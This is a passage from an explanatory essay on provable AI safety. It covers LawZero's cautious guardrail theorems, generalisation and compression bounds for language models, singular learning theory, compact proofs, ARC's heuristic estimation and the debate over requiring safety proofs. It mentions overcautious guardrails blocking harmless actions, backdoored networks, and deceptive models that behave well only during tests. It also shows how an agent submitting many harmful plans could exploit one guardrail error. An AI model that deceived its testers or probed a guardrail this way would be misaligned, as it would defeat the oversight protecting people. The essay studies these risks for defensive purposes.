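| It reacts slightly | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| It reacts strongly | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 4.7 per cent, so a guardrail that uses the average approves the action. But if the chemical reacts strongly, the real probability of harm is 60 per cent.

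One cautious rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm, here the strong reaction, and blocks the action because 60 per cent is over the threshold. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this rule never understates the true probability of harm, but their theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

Another rule works with changing conditions. It counts a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all likelier hypotheses, then uses the highest probability of harm among the plausible ones. If

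$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior probability of the true hypothesis}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule never understates the true probability of harm at any time. Suppose the three hypotheses started out equally likely and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence. They need an $\alpha$ below $0.05/3$, or about 0.0167. If they choose 0.016, the strong reaction is plausible and the guardrail blocks the chemical. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the strong reaction drops out and the highest remaining figure is 4 per cent, so the guardrail approves, but the theorem then provides less than 70 per cent confidence.

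If the chemical does not react, the cautious rule has blocked a useful treatment that carries a risk of only 1 per cent. More evidence can correct this. Suppose the engineers test the chemical in a closed tank, where each hypothesis gives the same probability of harm as before. The weight of the strong-reaction hypothesis falls to 2.1 per cent after one harmless trial and to 0.9 per cent after another. The hypothesis then no longer counts as plausible, so the guardrail approves the chemical.

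If a million hypotheses were equally likely at the start, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00000005. A single far-fetched hypothesis could then block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

They tested the rules in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an explosion ended the episode if a reward exceeded a set limit, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to consider them all. Over 10,000 episodes, a very cautious setting prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. A lenient setting allowed frequent explosions. Settings in between performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

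### The theorem about dangerous predictors

A perfectly trained network would give the ideal predictor's answers, but real training stops before reaching that point. The main theorem of the 2026 paper therefore covers every step of training. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a system gradually escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. A rise in the harm's probability $p$ from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.

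Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective. They call the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training $R_{\text{shell}}$, and the most that training can multiply this share within a band $C_{\text{bad}}$. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

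The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most this product, so the average over all bands is too. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If the product is 1 or more, the theorem gives no protection.

The inequality holds under just the first two assumptions in the table. The others ensure that the bound is small, or that the ideal predictor is a safe and accurate target.

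| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Training multiplies the dangerous share in every band by at most a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Trained network |
| Training cannot produce predictors that had no chance of arising at the start | Trained network |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band before training | Untrained networks |
| Only the ideal predictor minimises the objective, and training includes enough questions about harm | Trained network |
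| Training ignores the consequences of releasing answers, and the network keeps no memory between questions | Trained network |
| With enough computation, the network approaches the ideal predictor and interprets questions as people intend | Trained network |
| Some available hypothesis describes the world correctly, and the data reveal more about it as they grow | Ideal predictor |
| The causal laws that will govern the future already governed the past | Ideal predictor |
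| The data separate claims from facts, and nobody chose the data or the prior to cause harm | Ideal predictor |
| Behind the guardrail, even the ideal predictor's many answers together stay within the risk limit | Ideal predictor |
| Withholding an answer is the safer choice, and the scaffold follows explicit, audited rules | Deployment |

The ideal predictor is also the theorem's standard for safety. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the ideal predictor may underestimate it, and the theorem does not count the resulting harm. Guaranteed safe AI has the same weakness when its world model is wrong.

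Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because causing harm takes many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a chatbot causes severe mental harm to 100 users, which takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

They also give a geometric version. Suppose predictors in a band can deviate from the ideal in a million directions and the harm depends on 10,000 of them. If the deviations point in random directions, on average 1 per cent of the total squared error falls on those 10,000. The probability that at least 2 per cent does is below $10^{-849}$.

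Both calculations treat errors as unrelated, which the theorem does not require. But a network could make all 10,000 errors because of a single internal rule, such as giving a low probability of harm to any plan that weakens human oversight. Training could be far more likely to produce that rule than to produce 10,000 separate accidental errors. The network also has to model deceptive people to predict them, so it may already have much of what it needs for coordinated deception.

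Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards such a rule for its consequences. The network also has to support its estimates with explanations in words, and the objective penalises explanations that contradict one another. These are good reasons to expect fewer dangerous networks than under ordinary training, but they do not quantify the risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations might leave out knowledge the network cannot express in words.

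### What LawZero has built and measured

Neither paper reports a trained Scientist AI, so there is no model size, benchmark score or comparison with an ordinary language model. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but give no measurements. The simulation with 1,024 hypotheses tests the cautious rules, not the proposed network.

The papers also do not measure how much computation approximate Bayesian inference takes. The predictor can answer directly or average over explanations that another network generates. If it averages over 20 explanations of ten statements each, it has to evaluate 200 statements and then answer the question 20 times. A guardrail needs two such estimates for each action, one with the action and one without, which makes 440 evaluations in total. Twenty explanations may still be too few. If only a hypothesis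 with a weight of one in a thousand predicts the danger, a random sample of 20 misses it 98 per cent of the time. The guardrail would need an efficient way to search for dangerous hypotheses, which the 2024 paper leaves as an open problem.

Training may also be expensive, because the design does not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that the converted data lose no information, so a network with the same architecture, data and compute could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary model, but they have not tested this. They suggest a cheaper early experiment, fine-tuning an existing model with their objective to look for gains in safety and reasoning.

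BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported in 2026 that LawZero had secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, which should allow a much larger test. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### Predictors and agents

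Customers increasingly want AI that carries out tasks, but a predictor only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run simulations and call other tools while the predictor stays neutral. A forecast or a ranked list of hypotheses may be most of what a scientist needs. But a company that wants software written and deployed needs an agent, and consequence invariance keeps the predictor from learning by trial and error in the outside world. Unless the scaffold or a separate agent makes up for this, the predictor will be less useful for such work.

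LawZero (2026) claims in a press release that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may be true of the predictor's own answers, since accuracy and safety both depend on staying close to the ideal, but the whole system does have a trade-off because a guardrail that blocks harmless actions makes it less useful.

Adding an agent may also bring back the danger the design was meant to remove. A simple program could use the predictor to estimate how much money each of 1,000 plans would earn, then carry out the most profitable one. The system as a whole would then pursue profit, even though the predictor had no goal. Bengio and colleagues consider this safer than a goal hidden in a network's weights, because people can read the program and a guardrail can check each plan. Their theorem does not cover the safety of such agents.

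An agent that searches widely can also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The theorem assumes that errors must be coordinated within the predictor to be dangerous, but here the agent provides the coordination and needs only one isolated mistake. This is a serious problem for LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail that has to work against capable agents. Limiting the number of attempts or shutting down an agent after several rejected plans would help.

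### Testing an imperfect network

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for anyone who doubts the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. If the network converges to the ideal predictor, and the ideal predictor is safe behind the guardrail, then the network becomes safe in the limit. This result does not cover a network whose training stopped early. Such a network could score well on average while making serious errors on a few questions about harm, because those questions may count for little in the score.

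They propose testing the theorem's assumptions by training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by their value of the training objective, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks in one group would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

The share before training is even harder to measure. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers cannot sample good predictors by generating random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating rare states. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ in practice. To bound them for a real network, researchers would need to know which networks training tends to produce, out of the many that fit the data.

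## Deriving guarantees from a theory of deep learning

Theorists who study ordinary deep learning also ask which networks training produces, a question LawZero leaves open about its predictor. They keep the architecture that works and try to understand it well enough to bound its behaviour. If they succeed, developers might get guarantees for the models they already build, with little loss of performance.

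### Why classical bounds failed

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples, provided both come from the same source. Classical bounds depend on how flexible a type of model is. A straight line cannot pass through a thousand scattered points, so if a line fits that many, the pattern is probably real.

Rademacher complexity is one measure of flexibility. Toss a coin for each of $n$ examples to give it a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the network $h$ of the given design that matches the labels best:

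$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\!\left[\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

The result is near 0 if no network can match random labels and near 1 if some network almost always can.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained standard networks on them. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters learned every random label. It scored about 10 per cent on new images, no better than guessing, while the same design trained on the true labels scored up to 89 per cent. Another network learned 95 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet's roughly one million training images.

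The complexity of these networks is therefore close to 1, and the classical bound allows any error rate. The experiment also rules out every other bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples. Such a bound is the same for both Inception networks. One of them does 90 points worse on new images than on training images, so the bound cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the other. A useful bound has to depend on the particular network that training found.

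### Counting the bits in a network

Compression bounds do this by measuring how short a description of the network can be. If $K$ bits are enough to reconstruct the network and its training set has $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the probability that the training error understates the true error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But training uses the data to choose the network, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. The proof gives each candidate a share $2^{-K}$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Shorter descriptions get larger shares, and with a suitable code the shares add up to at most 1. Solving $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta\,2^{-K}$ for $t$ gives the formula.

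For a description of one million bits, the added term is about 0.06 with 100 million examples and 0.59 with one million. In the second case, a network that makes no training errors might still be wrong on 59 per cent of new examples.

This bound can differ between Zhang and colleagues' two networks. A label chosen at random from ten carries about 3.3 bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 such labels needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The added term is then more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. A network that has learned real patterns may have a much shorter description.

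*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a sharper version of the bound to language models that grade other models' answers. When the training error is zero, such sharper versions shrink in proportion to $K/n$ instead of $\sqrt{K/n}$, so the 6 per cent in the example above falls to about 0.7 per cent.

### Bounds for language models

A generalization bound is vacuous if random guessing would satisfy it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. It counted each document as one example, and a training set has far fewer documents than a large model has parameters. The bounds therefore required compressing the models so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

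*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens (words or parts of words) instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the paper uses a theorem about sequences in which each step may depend on all earlier ones. It applies the theorem to Meta's Llama 2 models, with each weight rounded to 2 bits, on 1.2 trillion tokens of text.

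| Model | Certified limit on wrong next-token predictions | Certified limit on loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 47.9% | 4.51 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 58.3% | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee. At 2 bits per weight, its description takes roughly 140 billion bits, which adds about 0.20 to the error bound. The smallest model's 14 billion bits add about 0.06.

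The guarantee also limits the average error only for contexts in the sample of text, if the next token in each were drawn again. It does not cover new contexts, such as a question nobody has asked before.

The bound doesn't have to weaken as models grow, because developers usually train larger models on more text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, the number of bits per example stays constant as models grow. Larger models' loss also varies less from token to token, and rounding their weights does less damage, so the bound tightens.

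In a typical example from Finzi and colleagues, the bound adds 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) to a training loss of about 2. The model's perplexity is therefore about 7 during training, and the bound guarantees only that it is no worse than 45 afterwards. The bound is loose, but it improves with scale, unlike the widening gap described earlier.

Another way to shorten the description is to count the features a model uses instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.60 bits per token for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the paper's bound is 14.84 bits, barely better than guessing for that model. Lotfi and colleagues had obtained a bound of 7.61 for the same model with a much larger sample of text.

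The tightest recent bounds are for fine-tuned models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, rewarding it whenever a program confirmed its answer. To compute the bound, they count only the bits needed to describe the change from the original model. To keep that count low, they first trained a copy without restrictions, then used it to teach a second copy in which only a few numbers could change, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels.

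The certified accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy of the second copy, and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. For most subjects, the term for new questions subtracts 7 or 8 points with about 450,000 training questions. By the formula above, the description must be only several thousand bits long, about as much information as a paragraph of text.

The guarantee requires compressing the model, and the compressed copy keeps only 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such strong compression works for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The bound also assumes that the original model did not depend on the training questions. Many of these questions are public, so Qwen may already have been trained on some of them, in which case the guarantee would not strictly hold.

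A developer who only wants to certify average accuracy can more easily test the model on new questions. If the model answers 10,000 questions that had no influence on its training, its true accuracy is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points below its score. This holds for a model of any size, without compression. Compression bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why large networks generalise than for certifying their accuracy.

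### Average error and rare failures

Compression bounds and fresh tests are both poor at ruling out rare failures. A model that fails on one request in 10,000 has an excellent average score, but it fails 1,000 times a day if it handles ten million daily requests. To certify a failure rate below one in a billion for a network with a million-bit description, a developer would need about 700 trillion examples without a single failure, even with the sharper formula.

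Attackers are a bigger problem because a backdoor like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan classifier barely raises the average error, so a compression bound can be correct and tight even for the backdoored network.

The bound also covers only the kind of error the developer measured. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to extend learning theory from unseen examples to unseen requirements. It treats each requirement as a proxy for what people want, with its own error measure and source of examples, and a limit on acceptable error. It then examines how many proxies from a family a learner must observe to do well on the rest. For instance, a developer might train a model on 50 written rules and hope that it also follows rules nobody wrote down. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the written and unwritten rules are related, and it would not cover a rule unlike all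 the others.

### Singular learning theory

A compression bound is only as good as the shortest description anyone can find. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, leaving out a slowly varying factor,

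$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the good settings lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. If the loss is $w^4$, the bottom of the valley is flatter and $\lambda$ is ¼. In a simple statistical model with $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. In a neural network it is usually much smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the network's behaviour the same.

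The free-energy formula shows how a learner trades accuracy against complexity. For a region of weight settings with a lowest average training loss of $L$,

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\ln n.$$

A Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings by the evidence, favours the region with the lowest $F_n$. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.101 and a $\lambda$ of 100, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.100 and a $\lambda$ of 500. With one million examples, their free energies are about 102,400 and 106,900, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With ten million, they are about 1,011,600 and 1,008,100, so it prefers the complicated one, having switched at about 6.3 million. The theory predicts that a network's internal solution can change suddenly as data accumulate, even when the loss barely moves.

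In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of small transformers during training and used it to divide training into distinct stages. In language models, these stages matched changes in behaviour, such as learning common word pairs and later learning to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This is evidence that the learning coefficient can measure such changes, but weaker evidence that the theory can predict them, because the researchers identified the stages from networks they had already trained.

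The theory could help with alignment because tests cannot distinguish networks that behave alike on the test data. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs. They want to describe mathematically how patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, so that developers can choose data that produce safe behaviour.

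So far, the theory's guarantee covers only averages. Under Watanabe's conditions, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about $\lambda/n$ when $n$ is large. Ordinary training follows a single path downhill instead of weighing all settings, so the result applies to it only by analogy. A developer can use a change in $\lambda$ to detect that a network has reorganised, but not to tell whether the new solution is dangerous. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) adds that a weight in such a network has no unique role, so nobody can check the designer's intention by inspecting the weights.

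### Compact proofs

A proof about one trained network can cover every input if someone understands how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on all the inputs proves its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

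The researchers reverse-engineered one network and found that it uses a simple method. Its attention step gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by one, then copies the numbers it attends to. Nearly all the weight falls on 50 in the list 50, 45, 45, 45, but only 53 per cent does in the list 50, 49, 49, 49, so lists of close numbers are harder for the network.

Because attention takes a weighted average, the worst case occurs when the less important numbers are all the same. For the list 7, 12, 50, 31, it is enough to check the largest number, 50, and the last number, 31, with two 7s and then with two 12s. If the network is right in these cases, it is right on the original list. A proof therefore has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four and can reuse many intermediate results. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple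 approximations and assume the worst about the remainder.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof with approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximations of two parts, with crude limits on what they leave out | 4 million | 0.0003% |

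The three-number proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five points lower. Among the shorter proofs, certified accuracy was higher for networks that followed the simple method more closely.

The last row shows how unexplained noise can make a bound useless. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects of 0.001 each, with random signs. They typically add up to about 0.1, because most cancel out. Unless we can prove that they cancel, we have to allow for a total of 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and multiplied the worst-case errors, the result was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the noise cancels. In a deep network, the noise would pass through many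 more layers.

The method has since worked on one other kind of small network. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof was three times faster than trying every input, and it certified at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

Compact proofs can also test explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation can make the bound useless but never false, so an untrusted AI could supply the explanation, just as it could supply proofs about conventional programs. This would be a strong guarantee for a large model, because it covers the whole specified set of inputs. It still requires formal definitions of those inputs and of a right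 answer. Like the other bounds on average performance, it does not show which inputs the network gets wrong.

### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with noise by estimating its typical effect instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their work, aims to do this. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose treating two quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model reveals a password only if two internal checks both fail, and each fails on one input in 1,000. Presuming independence gives an estimated leak rate of one in a million. If someone then shows that the same unusual phrase defeats both checks, the estimate rises towards one in 1,000.

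Such an estimate can be wrong, so it is not a proof. In 2022, there was also no formal standard for a good estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one possible standard, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now judges its methods by whether they beat random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* explains. To estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10 per cent by sampling, a tester needs about 100 million runs, and a one-in-a-billion rate requires about 100 billion. A method that uses the network's structure could multiply small probabilities together without needing to observe a failure. ARC conjectures that for anything sampling can estimate, some method based on structure does at least as well with the same resources. It calls this the matching sampling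 principle.

The newest result supports the conjecture in a simple setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies networks with random weights, for example with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its algorithms pass an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. For one ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.02. In later layers the distribution is no longer exactly normal, so the algorithms also track corrections to its shape. For the same amount of computation, the estimates were more accurate than sampling, and the advantage was larger for rarer events.

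These networks are untrained. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* treats trained networks as the next extension, which is harder because training creates coordination that a presumption of independence leaves out. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a researcher's notes on the agenda, describes a possible way to account for it by building up a string of advice about the network's structure during training, using no more computation than the training itself. In earlier work on trained transformers with one to four layers, methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

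Whether this can scale depends on whether surprising behaviour always has a reason that an estimator can use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that no outrageous coincidence happens without a reason. If it also holds for networks, even a hidden backdoor would have an explanation, but that explanation may be infeasible to find, as the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. Advice recorded during training might help with accidental backdoors, but not with those planted by a contractor who controls the training and leaves out the relevant advice.

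If its methods work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would use them to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that this requires a well-defined mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world. The estimator must also stay accurate under adversarial pressure, since training would otherwise favour models whose dangers it misses. The developer would still have to solve the specification problem, and would get an estimate instead of a certainty.

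*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the effort has between one and ten full-time researchers. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. In *returning to arc*, its returning executive director expects rapid growth but calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

### The prospect of a scientific theory

Many theorists now expect a theory broader than a set of separate bounds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, comparable to the branches of physics. It cites simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, the simpler behaviour of infinitely wide or deep networks, and regular laws, such as loss falling steadily as compute increases. Theorists have also learned to transfer training settings from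 small models to large ones, and they find similar internal structures in networks trained separately.

Researchers have good reason to be optimistic about a theory of deep learning, because they can record every weight and repeat every training run, which few other sciences allow. Sceptics object that a fundamental theory is impossible or would not matter. Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice and that no one has yet found a simple description of real data. The lack of one is a serious problem for safety, because what a network learns depends on its data as much as on its design.

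The theory Simon and colleagues describe would predict averages. They compare it to statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and they prioritize accurate predictions of typical behavior over worst-case bounds. A developer could use such a theory to forecast a model's overall loss before training it, or to notice that a training run had gone wrong. But they expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. An attacker's prompt and a planted backdoor are both handcrafted, so the theory might fail where a safety guarantee matters most. It could still help indirectly by giving researchers who reverse-engineer networks a firmer basis for their explanations, which would make compact proofs easier to find.

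Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a better theory of generalisation would make tests more informative, but object that the conclusions would still rest on assumptions about the data the system receives in use. Like test results, a correct prediction about a medical assistant would stop applying if conditions changed, for instance if patients started pasting in advice from other AI systems.

A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, and a theory of deep learning could provide evidence about the network that no world model contains. The two approaches can therefore support each other. For example, engineers could use a generalisation bound to estimate how often a self-driving car's camera network misreads a distance, then include that error rate in the world model used to check the car's actions. The combined guarantee would hold only on roads where the error rate still applied,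 so the car would also need a monitor to detect when conditions had changed.

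## Whether to require safe-by-design methods for powerful models

An engineer can use a world model, a theory of learning, or both. A government that sets rules for powerful models has a harder choice, because a requirement excludes every system that doesn't meet it. The government could allow only models that come with a proof of safety, or it could accept other evidence too. By late 2026, advocates of proof and some leading developers agreed that companies should have to show that their most powerful models are safe, but disagreed about what evidence should count.

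### The case for requiring proof

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest demand. They call proof "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They expect a hostile AI to find and exploit a weakness wherever no proof of safety exists.

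They would enforce the rule through hardware. Each program would carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, an idea George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis, and makers of powerful chips would have to build them to run only programs that have one. Other machines would make similar checks. In one of their examples, terrorists want to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof before acting, so a single working check could stop the attack.

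Tegmark and Omohundro cite Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as a supporter of proof-carrying code. Russell also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple and colleagues, and it is less strict about the form of the evidence. They would accept a safety argument based on tests, theory or both, provided it gives a quantified guarantee. They expect tests to fall short once models substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy, partly because a deceptive model could recognise a test and behave well only during it. For such models, they expect developers to need a world model, although they concede that extracting a readable program from the network might also work.

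The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to supply methods that such a rule would need. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on undetectable backdoors came up earlier, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, along with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want designers to specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms that people can analyse before deployment. RESI does not propose a particular law, but it says technical success will also require influencing regulation and enforcement.

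### Too late or too narrow

Some critics doubt that anyone could ever prove a powerful AI safe. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised".

The general claim is too strong, since the seL4 kernel is a complicated program with a proof of correctness, and AI agents can now prove whole small projects correct. Goertzel's narrower objection is harder to answer. He doubts that anyone can prove in advance that a buildable AGI would keep to a goal such as treating people safely, and nobody has yet written a formal version of that goal.

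Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful world models of people and biology are feasible, but also considers current industry practice irresponsible and inadequate. A critic can therefore reject a proof requirement without believing that developers should be left alone.

Other critics worry that RESI's approach may not be fast enough. RESI answers, "It has to be". That expresses a need, but RESI also offers cryptography as some evidence, since the field advanced quickly once the right people worked on the right questions. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and by 1985 Goldwasser and two colleagues had introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

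Nine years is fast for a new field but may still be too slow for AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. If a government required proofs before anyone knew how to produce them, the rule would effectively ban powerful models until someone worked out how. Tegmark and Omohundro might accept this, since they note that control over chips and chip factories could also be used to slow the most advanced AI.

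Researchers in deep-learning theory, interpretability and testing study the models that companies already sell, so any progress is useful immediately. None of these fields can yet put a reliable bound on rare failures in a frontier model. *The Singapore Consensus*, which drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, recommends research in all three alongside guaranteed safety by design. It follows the principle of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection make up for one another's failures, and notes that a guarantee can cover some modules of a system and not others.

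Dalrymple and colleagues also want a portfolio of safety methods. Because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive, they would fund both cheap tests that work now and proofs that may take years, so that society has the best protection available at any given time. This is sensible advice for a research funder, but a regulator needs something more specific, because if the law accepts any method in the portfolio, developers can choose the cheapest one.

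### Bridges, aircraft, medicines and encryption

Supporters of a requirement often point to older industries. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. They credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with later reducing failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument against relying on machines that nobody understands. But engineers also needed better steel, inspections and generous safety margins, and their theory was one of loads and materials. The example therefore supports work on a theory of deep learning at least as much as it supports machine-checked proofs. Bridge builders also had a clear specification, since a bridge has to carry a stated load in a stated wind.

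Aviation rules set the kind of numerical limit on risk that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Airliner designers must show that any failure that would cause a crash is expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could confirm this, because a single aircraft would take 114,000 years to fly that long. Designers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of parts and their backups.

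But regulators don't apply this number to software errors. They require developers to follow a strict process of written requirements, reviews and tests, and they accept formal proofs in place of some tests. So even in aviation, the software that most resembles AI has no quantified guarantee. The analogy best supports independent approval before anyone uses a system.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with drug approval, in which a company has to prove to experts at the US Food and Drug Administration that a product meets safety standards. Health regulators have traditionally relied on clinical trials and statistics, as *Science of Safe AI* explains, so "prove" here doesn't mean deriving a medicine's safety from a mathematical model of the body. Drug approval is a good model for placing the burden on the developer, but it also shows that society accepts strong evidence short of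 mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro could fairly reply that attackers and capable agents search for weaknesses in software, whereas patients don't search for ways to make a medicine fail.

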